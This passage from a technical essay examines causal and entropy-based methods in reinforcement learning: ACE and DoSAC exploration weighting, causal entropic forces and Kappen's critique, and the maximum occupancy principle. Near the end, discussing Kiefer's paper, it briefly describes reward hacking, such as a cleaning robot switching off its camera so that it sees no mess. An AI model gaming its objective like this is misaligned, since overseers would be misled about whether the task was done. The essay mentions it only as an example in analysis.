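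A bigger concern is that causal capacity measures uncertainty that the agent may only partly control. Yu and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit on how much any action can reduce uncertainty about the next state, but the actual reduction may be zero. The lamp has a causal capacity of 1 bit whether or not its button is connected. The same score, the entropy of the next state, did much worse than causal action influence in Seitzer and colleagues' detection tests. Causal capacity probably works in mazes because walls, not chance, determine where the agent can go. In a building where crowds pushed the agent around, a spot where it had no control over its direction could have the same causal capacity as a crossroads.

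## Robot learning with exploration weighted by effect on reward

A robot arm learning to hammer in a nail can move in three directions and change its grip. At first it varies all of these at random, and most of the variation achieves nothing. Causal action influence helps by rewarding the arm when it can affect an object, but it does so even when the effect doesn't help with the task. Two later methods, ACE and DoSAC, add causal reasoning to the bonus that many learning algorithms give for varied actions.

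### Soft actor-critic

Both methods modify soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. SAC trains a policy network, the "actor", alongside "critic" networks that estimate how much each action is worth. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [reward at step t + α H(action given state at step t)],

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The temperature α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. Many versions adjust it automatically to keep the entropy near a target, including the one that *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) applies to two-armed space robots.

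The policy depends only on the current state, so the entropy terms add up to the causal entropy of the agent's actions, apart from the discounting. The best policy is soft-optimal, with β = 1/α. SAC therefore trains the kind of agent that researchers assume when they use maximum causal entropy to infer a reward from behaviour. In SAC, however, the designer adds the entropy bonus to stop the agent from settling on the first thing that works.

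The arm's action has four dimensions: sideways movement, depth, height and grip. For each dimension, the actor outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, as *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes. The agent draws a number from each curve and squashes it to between −1 and 1. Before the squashing, a dimension with spread σ has an entropy of 1.42 + ln σ nats. Doubling any dimension's spread therefore adds 0.69 nats, so SAC rewards varying a useless movement as much as varying a useful one.

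The arm then explores more in the movements that affect the reward less. Suppose that missing the best position by e reduces the reward by 4e² sideways but only e² in depth, and that α is 0.2. Ignoring the squashing and any later steps, the soft-optimal policy has a standard deviation of 0.16 sideways and 0.32 in depth. The arm varies its depth twice as much because errors in depth reduce the reward less.

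SAC is still a standard choice for training robots, and *D-SPEAR* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for manipulation tasks. A better way to allocate its exploration would therefore be useful.

### How ACE weights the bonus

Ji, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, replaced the equal bonus with a weighted one:

w₁H(a₁ given s) + w₂H(a₂ given s) + w₃H(a₃ given s) + w₄H(a₄ given s).

Each weight reflects how strongly that dimension affects the reward. In the example above, weights of 1.6 sideways and 0.4 in depth would make both spreads 0.2. Training works as follows:

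1. The arm acts, and the algorithm stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. Every 10,000 steps, a statistical method called DirectLiNGAM estimates the effect of each action dimension on the reward from the latest 10,000 steps. These estimates supply the new weights.
3. The algorithm trains the actor and critics as in SAC, but with the weighted bonus.
4. Every 200,000 steps, it checks how many of the networks' units have nearly stopped learning. A unit counts as dormant if its gradient, which determines how much training changes it, is at most 2.5% of the average in its layer. The algorithm then mixes random values into the networks in proportion to the share of dormant units, up to a limit of 80%. If 30% are dormant, each connection keeps 70% of its old value and takes the other 30% from a freshly initialised network.

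The resets are there because weighted exploration can get stuck. If the weights favour one movement too strongly, the arm may keep repeating it and never try another that the task needs.

In the hammering task, the weights for height and grip were high at first, when the arm was still learning to reach down and hold the hammer. Sideways movement and depth became more important as the arm learned where to move the hammer. Towards the end, grip became more important again because the arm needed it for fast, stable blows.

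A linear estimate would produce shifts like these even if each movement's importance stayed the same throughout learning. If the penalty for a sideways error e is 4e², an arm that typically lands 0.5 too far to the left gains reward at a rate of 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 by moving right. Once its movements centre on the best position, errors to the left and right reduce reward equally, so the estimated linear effect is zero. Sideways accuracy is just as important as before, but shifting the average movement can no longer increase reward. The weights are therefore better understood as showing where a change would help now, which is arguably what exploration needs.

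The weights are also the same in every state. Grip matters a lot when the hand is at the hammer and very little on the way there, but it gets the same weight at both moments. Causal action influence, by contrast, is calculated separately for each state.

### The test for a causal link

Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an action dimension directly causes the reward if and only if the two remain statistically dependent given the state and all other action dimensions. For the hammering arm, this means comparing moments when the arm is in the same position, moves the same way sideways and in depth, and grips equally hard. If the reward still varies with the vertical movement, that movement is a cause.

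This is a form of probabilistic causality that closely resembles Cartwright's rule of holding the other causes fixed, but it is more lenient. Cartwright requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every situation, whereas here any change in that probability, in any situation, is enough. Lowering the arm can be a cause of reward even if it helps above the nail and hurts elsewhere.

The proof and the estimates rely on these assumptions:

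- Nothing hidden influences both the actions and the reward.
- Once a variable's direct causes are known, it depends on nothing else except its own effects (the Markov condition).
- No two influences cancel out exactly, so every causal link leaves a trace in the statistics (faithfulness).
- To measure the strength of an effect, effects must be linear and the random variation must not follow a bell curve.

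The proof also concerns unlimited data, while each estimate uses 10,000 steps.

The first assumption is reasonable because the actor chooses each action from the recorded state and fresh random numbers. DirectLiNGAM needs non-Gaussian noise to work out which variable causes which, but timing already establishes that an action comes before its reward. That condition therefore matters less here, even though the algorithm draws its actions from Gaussian distributions before squashing changes their shape.

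The assumption of linearity is harder to defend. Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to be on the left, in the centre or on the right. The reward is 1 on either side and 0 in the centre, whatever the grip, and the arm grips one unit harder on average on either side than in the centre. A linear model can't represent a reward that is the same on both sides but lower in the middle, so fitting one attributes some of the difference in reward to grip. If random variation in grip is as large as the variation due to position, the estimated effect of grip is 0.5, although the true effect is zero.

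The test also uses only the reward at the same step. Picking up the hammer may earn nothing until the nail moves, in which case its estimated effect is zero. This matters less when the designer rewards intermediate progress. With sparse rewards, which come only on success, all 10,000 steps may contain no reward, in which case the test cannot estimate any effect.

### Results and ablations

Ji and colleagues compared ACE with SAC and with TD3, another standard algorithm, in simulated tasks. On the sparse-reward tasks they added random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Each result averages six runs, and ACE used the same settings throughout.

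| Task group | Number of tasks | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop manipulation | 14 | 2.1 times |
| Locomotion | 9 | 1.1 times |
| Dexterous hands | 3 | 2.2 times |
| Sparse rewards | 6 | 3.7 times |

On some of the hardest manipulation tasks, such as moving an object past a wall, ACE succeeded every time while the standard methods performed poorly. ACE took an average of 0.69 hours longer to train than SAC.

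These figures reflect the weighting and the resets together, and Ji and colleagues also tested each separately. The weighted bonus without resets still beat SAC on manipulation tasks, and on three sparse-reward tasks it also beat random network distillation. In locomotion it did as well as the full method or better, so the resets added little there. Resets without the weighted bonus improved SAC too.

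The resets seem to have been essential to some of the most impressive results. On the task with the wall, the weighted bonus alone left many units dormant and performed poorly. Ji and colleagues explain that the wall at first biased exploration towards vertical movement and grip, and that the resets freed the arm from this bias. They also found the resets especially valuable with sparse rewards, where the 3.7-fold improvement occurred and the causal estimates have the least information.

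Replacing DirectLiNGAM with Dagma, another causal discovery method, gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't depend on one algorithm. Shuffling the weights among the dimensions would have been a more informative control. If the arm learned just as fast when the exploration weight meant for its grip was applied to its height, the benefit would come from uneven exploration in general, not from knowing what causes reward.

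### A less favourable comparison

In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) reran ACE to compare it with their own method, CIP. The table shows scores averaged over four runs for eight of their 15 locomotion tasks.

| Task | SAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,062 | 5,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,888 | 9,390 |
| Hopper | 2,266 | 2,312 |
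| Walker2d | 5,251 | 4,922 |
| Cheetah Run | 767 | 863 |
| Hopper Stand | 936 | 912 |
| Quadruped Walk | 930 | 933 |
| Reacher Hard | 980 | 973 |

ACE did worse than SAC on five of the eight tasks, although several of the differences are small. Ji and colleagues singled out Walker2d and HalfCheetah as tasks where ACE did particularly well, but here it scored 6% and 14% below SAC. ACE also made no significant progress on opening a door with a simulated hand with up to 28 separately controlled movements. These results don't refute the original ones, because researchers have less reason to tune a competing method than their own, but they suggest that the 10% improvement in locomotion is fragile.

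CIP uses ACE's weights in a different bonus, the weighted entropy of the action given the state minus the weighted entropy that remains once the next state is known. This difference is a version of the mutual information used in empowerment. An agent that chooses at random whether to press a disconnected lamp button earns 0.69 nats from SAC's bonus. If the state records only whether the lamp is lit, the agent earns nothing from CIP's bonus, because the next state gives no information about whether it pressed the button.

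CIP also creates extra training data by taking recorded steps and swapping details between them that don't affect the reward. It had the best score on six of the eight tasks and learned to open the door almost every time. Without the empowerment bonus, its HalfCheetah score fell from 12,594 to 10,986, about the same as SAC's. Weighting by effect on reward may therefore work better when an action must also make a visible difference to earn the bonus.

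### DoSAC and backdoor adjustment

ACE assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed DoSAC to deal with them. They replace the usual entropy bonus with

H(action given do(state)),

the unpredictability of the action if someone set the state from outside. They call this causal entropy, but it is a form of interventional entropy, with the action as the outcome. It concerns how the situation affects the action, whereas ACE's weights concern how the action affects the reward.

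Suppose a faulty motor pushes the hammering arm to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the push tends to persist. If the arm is now left of the nail, there is a 90% chance that it last moved left. After a move to the left, it moves left again with probability 0.8, and after a move to the right it moves left with probability 0.2. The record then gives

P(moves left given left of nail) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

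Part of this association comes from the motor, which both put the arm on the left and keeps pushing it left. Pearl calls such a route a backdoor path, because it enters the supposed cause from behind. Backdoor adjustment closes the path by averaging over the past in its overall proportions, and not in the proportions found among arms that are already on the left:

P(moves left given do(left of nail)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

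The entropy of the action rises from 0.57 to 0.69 nats. If nothing hidden links the past to the present action, the two probabilities are equal, and Vo and colleagues prove that DoSAC's objective is then the same as SAC's.

DoSAC uses two networks to sample an action. A "backdoor reconstructor" estimates the previous state and action from the current state. The actor then selects an action based on the current state and these estimates.

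This procedure doesn't match the formula. The adjustment requires a past sampled from the whole record, but the reconstructor samples one that fits the current state. For an arm left of the nail, an accurate reconstructor outputs a previous move left 90% of the time. The sampled action is then a move left with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, the same as without the adjustment. Vo and colleagues average over other states in their derivation, but then substitute the current state as an approximation, which removes the adjustment. Giving the reconstructor a randomly chosen state from the record would restore it.

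### Whether the injected noise is a confounder

To test DoSAC, Vo and colleagues added random noise to the agents' actions. The agent chose an action based on the current state, and the simulator added the noise before carrying it out. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in three of the four tasks, which is very large for actions that SAC normally keeps between −1 and 1.

To be a confounder of the kind DoSAC assumes, this noise would have to affect the current state through the previous action and also affect the current action by another route. Vo and colleagues' causal diagram includes such routes, since each hidden disturbance influences the next disturbance and the next action. But they describe the noise in the experiment as drawn from the same distribution at each step, with no link over time. The previous disturbance affects the arm's current position but is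 independent of the next disturbance, so there is no backdoor path and the noise acts only like an unreliable motor.

The noise doesn't confound the choice of action either, because the agent chooses before the noise arrives and bases its choice only on the state. Setting the state would give the same probabilities as observing it. A better test would choose a random push once per attempt and keep it constant, like the faulty motor. Even then, removing the association might not help the arm, because its position indicates which way the motor is probably pushing, and a good policy would use that information to push back.

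### DoSAC's benchmark results

Vo and colleagues tested DoSAC on three simulated walking robots and a simulated moon lander, with five runs per method. They trained agents with the noise ("noisy") or without it ("clean") and tested them under both conditions.

| Training and test | Method | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, then clean | SAC | 1,553 | 1,079 | 652 | 271 |
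| | ACE | 1,400 | 1,218 | 3,573 | 74 |
| | DoSAC | 2,252 | 2,361 | 3,984 | 282 |
| Noisy, then noisy | SAC | 39 | 421 | 31 | 271 |
| | ACE | 14 | 431 | 813 | −22 |
| | DoSAC | 45 | 525 | 821 | 283 |
| Clean, then clean | SAC | 496 | 2,285 | 944 | 273 |
| | ACE | 4,156 | 3,112 | 1,464 | 261 |
| | DoSAC | 3,502 | 3,630 | 2,272 | 274 |

DoSAC scored highest of the three methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But when the noise continued during testing, its leads over SAC on Ant and over ACE on Walker2d were well within the margin of error. On the three walking robots, agents trained without noise and then tested with it scored poorly with every method. On Humanoid, DoSAC scored 301.5 and SAC 301.3.

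The results without noise are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. DoSAC should be equivalent to SAC when there are no confounders, yet it scored seven times as high on Ant. Something other than causal adjustment must explain that gap, and it could also explain the gaps in the noisy tests. One candidate is the guessed past, which gives the actor an extra source of randomness and lets it represent more complicated distributions than a single bell curve. A version of DoSAC that fed the actor random numbers instead of a guessed past would test this.

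A weak baseline is another possible explanation. SAC scored only 496 on Ant after two million steps here, whereas Cao and colleagues report 6,062 after one million, though with different settings. Oddly, SAC also did better on the clean version of Ant after training with noise than without it.

The evidence on ACE has the same problem. On Ant, ACE scores more than eight times as high as SAC in Vo and colleagues' clean experiment, but SAC scores slightly higher in Cao and colleagues'. Vo and colleagues took SAC from a public code library and ACE from the original researchers' code, so some of the difference may come from programming details.

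### Efficiency and purpose

Ji and colleagues say their causal weights show that agents "purposefully focus" on different movements as they learn. But DirectLiNGAM calculates the weights outside the agent, and the training algorithm uses them to determine which variation to reward. The arm doesn't choose what to focus on, and its policy network never receives the weights as input.

A large weight isn't evidence of a goal either. If a firmer grip earns more reward, grip gets a large weight even while the arm is still opening and closing its hand at random. Like the coin-flipping mouse, which could have gone to the cheese, the arm has an effective action available but isn't yet using it to pursue a goal.

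Whether the trained arm is purposeful depends on its behaviour. If the goal is to drive in the nail, an arm that ACE has trained to succeed nine times in ten gets the same MEG score as one that SAC took longer to train to that level. ACE may reach that level sooner, so it may produce a more goal-directed arm at any given point in training, but a faster simulator or a better learning rate would have the same effect.

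The case for purpose is stronger for the arm and its training algorithm together, because they would adapt if their actions had different effects, which is Kenton and colleagues' test. If hammering started to lose reward, ACE would re-estimate the effects of the arm's movements within 10,000 steps, so it might adapt more quickly than SAC. But SAC passes the same test without causal weights, because its critics also learn from the rewards that follow each action.

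## Purposeful-looking behaviour without any reward

Researchers have described systems that maximise some form of entropy, with no reward at all, and appear to balance poles, use tools and outwit predators. We might expect aimless behaviour instead, because taking the reward away from soft actor-critic leaves the agent with only the bonus for varied actions.

### A force towards more possible futures

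In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards states that can arise in more ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) extended this idea from present arrangements to possible futures.

They start with a system in state x and consider every path it could follow over the next τ seconds, the time horizon. Path entropy is the average surprise of those paths:

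S(x, τ) = −Σ P(path given x) ln P(path given x).

The force points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest:

F = T × (slope of S at x),

where T, the "causal path temperature", sets its strength.

For example, suppose someone wanders along a corridor of five squares. At each step they move one square left or right with equal probability, except that at either end they can only turn back. Over two steps, the path entropy depends on where they start:

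| Starting square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

From the middle there are four equally likely paths, so the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. From an end square, the first move is certain and only the second is random, so the entropy is lower. A causal entropic force would therefore push the walker towards the middle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer call path entropy "causal" because every path follows from the present state. Unlike the causal entropy of an agent's actions, path entropy includes all the randomness in a system, and the system does not have to make choices.

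### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, a particle moved around a two-dimensional box under random jostling. With the force switched on, the particle moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.

Another simulation had a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the path entropy also included the pole's motion. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle, so more futures are open to it. The cart succeeded only if the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the time the pole would take to swing through a half-circle under gravity.

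The remaining simulations imitated intelligence tests for animals such as chimpanzees and crows. In the tool-use puzzle, the force acted on a large disc. One small disc sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. The large disc knocked the outer small disc into the tube, which drove the inner one out, and the large disc could then push it around.

In the cooperation puzzle, a separate force acted on each of two discs in separate compartments. A string with a handle at each end ran around a bar that held a third disc out of reach. The two discs lined up and pushed both handles down together, which brought the third disc within reach. The designers chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling separately, and started the discs at unequal positions so that success required coordinated timing.

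Nobody programmed these outcomes as targets, but the designers decided which objects the force acted on and which movements counted towards path entropy. They also chose puzzles in which the impressive result made more futures possible. If freeing the trapped disc had jammed all the others in place, the same force should have kept that disc in the tube.

A comment in *link causal entropic forces*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that any program that maximises some quantity will solve some problems, and someone can then label the discs "hand", "tool" and "food". The objection isn't entirely fair, since the puzzle follows an established animal test, but the labels make the result seem more purposeful than a description of colliding discs would.

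### The dispute over the wider claims

The science writer Philip Ball (2013) wrote favourably about the work in April 2013, although he noted that there was no real reason for particles to obey the force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis were much more critical in the *New Yorker*. Ball protested at first, then partly changed his mind.

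Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, discusses two of their objections, one of which was that the physics was made up, because real particles don't look ahead. Ball disagreed, since physicists often learn something by asking how a system would behave under an invented rule. Davis attributed the disagreement to their different disciplines. A physicist may admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more, and care little whether those theories are simple.

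The other objection was to the claims Wissner-Gross made outside the paper, and Ball came to agree with it. A video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, compared the discs to cooperating animals and said that the software could make money trading stocks without being told to. Ball asked whether it had really made money or had only done acceptably in a simple simulated market. Wissner-Gross also told Inside Science that he and his colleagues viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", a claim too broad for four simulations to support.

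The complaint that the force is invented physics is weaker, because Wissner-Gross and Freer also suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. The force would then be a decision rule rather than a law of nature. Much of the intelligence, however, would come from the agent's model and its ability to plan ahead.

Canessa (2013) argued in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that the main equations had already appeared in Canessa's own 2004 work on a simpler model.

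### Kappen's objection that the force is zero

The physicist Hilbert Kappen made a more fundamental criticism in December 2013. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula gives no force at all in systems like those that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. When time advances in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The next state is the current state, plus a drift due to forces such as gravity, plus random noise from a bell curve with variance ν.
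2. The drift moves the centre of the bell curve but doesn't change its width. In one dimension, the entropy of a single step is therefore ½ ln(2πν) + ½, which depends only on the noise.
3. The path entropy is the sum of these one-step entropies, each averaged over the states the system might have reached by then.
4. If ν is the same in every state, averaging changes nothing. Over N steps the path entropy is N × [½ ln(2πν) + ½], wherever the system started.
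5. A quantity that is the same everywhere has no slope, so the force is zero.

With ν = 1, each step contributes 1.42 nats, so 100 steps contribute 142 nats whether the pole starts upright or hanging down.

The corridor shows the same thing if a walker who tries to step into the end wall stays put. Every step then has two equally likely outcomes, so the path entropy over two steps is 1.39 from every square, and nothing pushes the walker to the middle.

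Path entropy measures how unpredictable the sequence of pushes is, not how far apart different pushes take the pole. An upright pole appears to have more futures because a small push soon changes its angle a lot, but this doesn't increase the path entropy. The entropy of the pole's final position would depend on where the pole started, and so might an estimate that treated similar paths as the same, but neither is the quantity in the formula.

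Kappen considers several ways the force might still arise. If walls absorb particles, path entropy can depend on position, but the behaviour would then be due entirely to the walls. Kappen also points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions as elastic. A path that bounces is a mirror image of one that would have gone through the wall, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. This is correct if a path records momentum as well as position, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths do. However, their derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. If this means that walls remove options, as in the first corridor, there is a force. If particles always bounce, no path leaves the region and Kappen's result holds.

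The argument also fails if some of the system's variables are hidden, because the visible ones then no longer form a Markov process. Kappen accepts that this might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle-in-a-box or cart-and-pole results.

In continuous time, path entropy diverges as the time steps become shorter. The usual remedy is to compare the system's paths with those of a reference system. This comparison can depend on the starting state and might produce the reported force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference system.

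Each step of Kappen's derivation is standard mathematics. Since the particle moved to the centre in the simulation, either the walls removed paths or the program calculated something other than the published formula. The simulations therefore don't show that path entropy produces lifelike behaviour, though they may show that some measure of how many futures remain open does.

### The maximum occupancy principle

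*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) develops an idea from a preprint, *Seeking entropy* (2022). Under its maximum occupancy principle, an agent's goal is to keep taking varied actions and visiting varied states for as long as possible. Food and safety matter only because the agent has to stay alive to do this.

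The agent chooses its policy to maximise the average of

Σₜ γᵗ [wₐ H(action given sₜ) + wₛ H(next state given sₜ and the action)],

where γ is the discount factor and wₐ and wₛ are the weights on action entropy and state entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions, chiefly that rarer transitions count for more and that occupancy adds up over successive steps.

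If wₛ is zero, the principle's objective is the discounted causal entropy of the agent's actions, which soft actor-critic also maximises when every reward is zero. If both weights are 1, the objective is the discounted entropy of the actions and the environment together, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example of an agent that chooses between an action that reveals an unknown fact about its world and one whose result is a coin toss. With both weights at 1, the agent prefers noise to information. It chooses the coin toss two thirds of the time, because the extra ln 2 of state entropy makes that action twice as likely as the other. With wₛ at zero, it would choose each action half the time.

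The term "state entropy" can also mean how evenly an agent divides its time among states in the long run. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) uses it in this sense and combines it with action entropy and ordinary reward. This measure differs from the state term of the maximum occupancy principle, which is always zero in a deterministic environment, even though an agent there can still divide its time evenly or unevenly.

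### Why the agent avoids death

The best policy comes from a version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = wₐ ln Σ exp{[wₛ H(next state given s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ given s, a) V(s′)] / wₐ}.

The outer sum runs over the available actions, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its exponential term in that sum. This is soft value iteration with state entropy in place of the reward, or with no reward term if wₛ is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has a single solution and that repeated updating converges to it.

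Death is a state with one available action, "stay", which lasts for ever. It offers no entropy, so its value is zero. Consider an agent with three actions, two of which leave it where it is while the third kills it. With wₐ = 1, wₛ = 0 and γ = 0.5, the equation becomes

V = ln[2 exp(0.5V) + 1],

so V = 1.76. The agent takes the fatal action with probability exp(−1.76) = 0.17, compared with 0.33 if it chose at random. If γ is 0.9, the probability falls to about 0.001. The agent avoids death because death would end its supply of choices, and the further ahead it looks, the more careful it is.

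### Mouse, pole, pet and robot

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared entropy-seeking agents with reward-seeking ones in several simulations. In the mouse, pole and robot experiments, the reward-seeker received a reward of 1 for each step it survived. It chose some actions at random and otherwise took the one it estimated to be best. The researchers adjusted the share of random actions so that both agents survived equally long on average.

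In the predator-prey simulation, a cat chased a mouse that needed food to keep up its energy. The food was outside the mouse's home, which the cat couldn't enter. The entropy-seeking mouse often approached the cat and led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the reward-seeking mouse's circuits were clockwise. The entropy-seeking mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving.

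*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the maximum occupancy principle to agents that receive only noisy observations, unlike the mouse, which always knew where the cat was.

In the cart-pole simulation, a run ended if the pole tilted by more than 36° or the cart reached the edge of its track. The reward-seeker kept the pole nearly upright, as did an agent seeking empowerment, the capacity of its actions to influence future states. The entropy-seeker swung the pole from side to side within the permitted range, a motion the researchers compare to dancing.

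Another agent shared its space with a pet that moved at random. The agent could open or close a fence by pressing a lever in one corner. With no weight on state entropy, it left the fence open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it had started. With equal weights on action and state entropy, the fence was open nearly all the time and the pet roamed freely. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions to increase the pet's freedom. But the pet's position counts only as a source of unpredictability in the agent's surroundings, so the agent would do the same for anything that moved at random, such as a blowing leaf.

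The most complex simulation was of a four-legged robot, which the researchers trained using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. A run ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay on its feet and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. A reward-seeking robot travelled much less and spent long periods without going anywhere. When the researchers added an energy supply and a source of food, the entropy-seeking robot went straight to the food and then wandered. The researchers compared its speeds before and after eating only in tests where it found the food.

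Valuing state entropy can also draw an agent to places where it has no control. In a world of four rooms, one room moved the agent at random regardless of its actions. Agents with a higher wₛ spent more time there, although those that looked far enough ahead avoided it because they couldn't reliably get food while inside.

### The reward that remains

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that these behaviours look genuinely goal-directed "to the human eye". This is their impression, not a result from testing observers, but the mouse does look as if it wants to live.

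By the definition used here, the impression of purpose is largely correct. The agent with three actions and γ = 0.9 has a MEG of 0.40 nats per choice for the goal of surviving that choice. But a mouse following the principle would choose between the ends of the corridor at random if its later options didn't depend on finding cheese. Like the coin-flipper, it would then have a MEG of zero for cheese.

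MEG can't test for the agent's official goal, because MEG needs a utility for each outcome, and entropy is a property of the whole policy rather than of a single outcome such as a left turn.

It is also questionable whether these agents have no reward. If k actions are available, the entropy of a choice is

H = ln k − (relative entropy between the policy and a uniform choice).

With wₛ at zero, the agent therefore behaves exactly as if it received a reward of ln k at every step and a penalty for departing from random choice. Away from the walls, the mouse has nine available moves, so its reward is ln 9 = 2.20 per step. A dead mouse has only one available action, so its reward is ln 1 = 0. The ln k term depends only on the state, so it meets Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own definition of an extrinsic reward. They also show that an agent with only the penalty would move at random, even if that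 killed it.

The purposeful behaviour therefore comes from the ln k term, which is mainly a reward for staying alive. The designers decided that being caught would end the mouse's choices, so the mouse avoids the cat even though its objective doesn't explicitly tell it to. If no state were fatal and every state offered the same number of actions, the value would be the same everywhere and the agent would wander at random. This resembles Kappen's result that identical noise in every state produces no force.

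The comparisons with reward-seekers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The reward-seeker is as likely to act randomly next to the cat as in a safe corner, while the entropy-seeker varies its behaviour where it is safe to do so. A soft-optimal agent rewarded for survival would behave like the entropy-seeker in this respect. Comparing those two agents would show whether removing the explicit reward makes any difference.

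An observer can still tell the possible goals apart by changing the environment. If the mouse never ran out of energy, it would keep visiting the food if it valued food for its own sake, but would have no reason to if it sought only entropy. Given two equally safe rooms, a mouse that cared only about survival would have no preference, while an entropy-seeking mouse would choose the room with more available actions. An entropy-seeking mouse does pursue food and survival, but only as means to entropy, so an observer may mistake them for its final goals.

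### Kiefer's claim about living agents

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that simulated agents like these have no motives of their own. He agrees that entropy maximisation under constraints describes motivation, and cites causal entropic forces and maximum occupancy as examples. But he holds that only living agents use entropy to generate their actions, and that merely calculating entropy doesn't give an agent motives.

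Kiefer's argument depends on how digital computers treat physical noise. A chip represents each 0 or 1 in a way that random movements of its electrons don't disturb, and a program that needs random numbers usually computes them by a fixed rule. Kiefer argues that in a living brain, small fluctuations combine into larger ones that help to shape beliefs, desires and actions. He compares a digital agent to a message spelled out in flaming letters. A fire grows by itself once lit, but the message depends on someone else controlling where the fire burns.

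Kiefer also argues that living things can change what drives them. People alter their habits, and even innate fears can change permanently. A simulated agent can adjust many of its parameters, but the program that defines it remains fixed, and any motive it has to change its objective comes from that objective. He thinks this explains reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in ways its designer didn't intend, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess.

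The simulations offer little support for the claim that the physical source of randomness matters to behaviour. If the simulated mouse's random numbers came from a physical source, such as electrical noise, with the same probabilities, its policy, causal entropy and MEG would stay the same. Kiefer considers such a change only a first step, because in living things variability runs through the whole system. But we could not then tell from behaviour alone whether an agent had real motives, and he gives no measurement that could settle the question.

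His explanation of reward hacking is also doubtful. He suggests that entropy maximisation generally prevents it, but a short-sighted entropy-seeker can get stuck in a noisy room, which looks like the same failure with a different objective. He acknowledges that people stimulate their own pleasure centres with drugs, so being alive doesn't prevent reward hacking either. And computers aren't the only systems with a fixed lowest level, since a cell can't change the laws of chemistry.

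Kiefer concedes that by his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, because they share the same basic kind of motivation. He also allows that artificial systems could count as living in his sense if they used physical noise in the right way. His argument is more plausible as an account of what it takes to care about anything than of purposeful behaviour, since we can predict that the simulated mouse will run from the cat even if it doesn't care whether it is caught.
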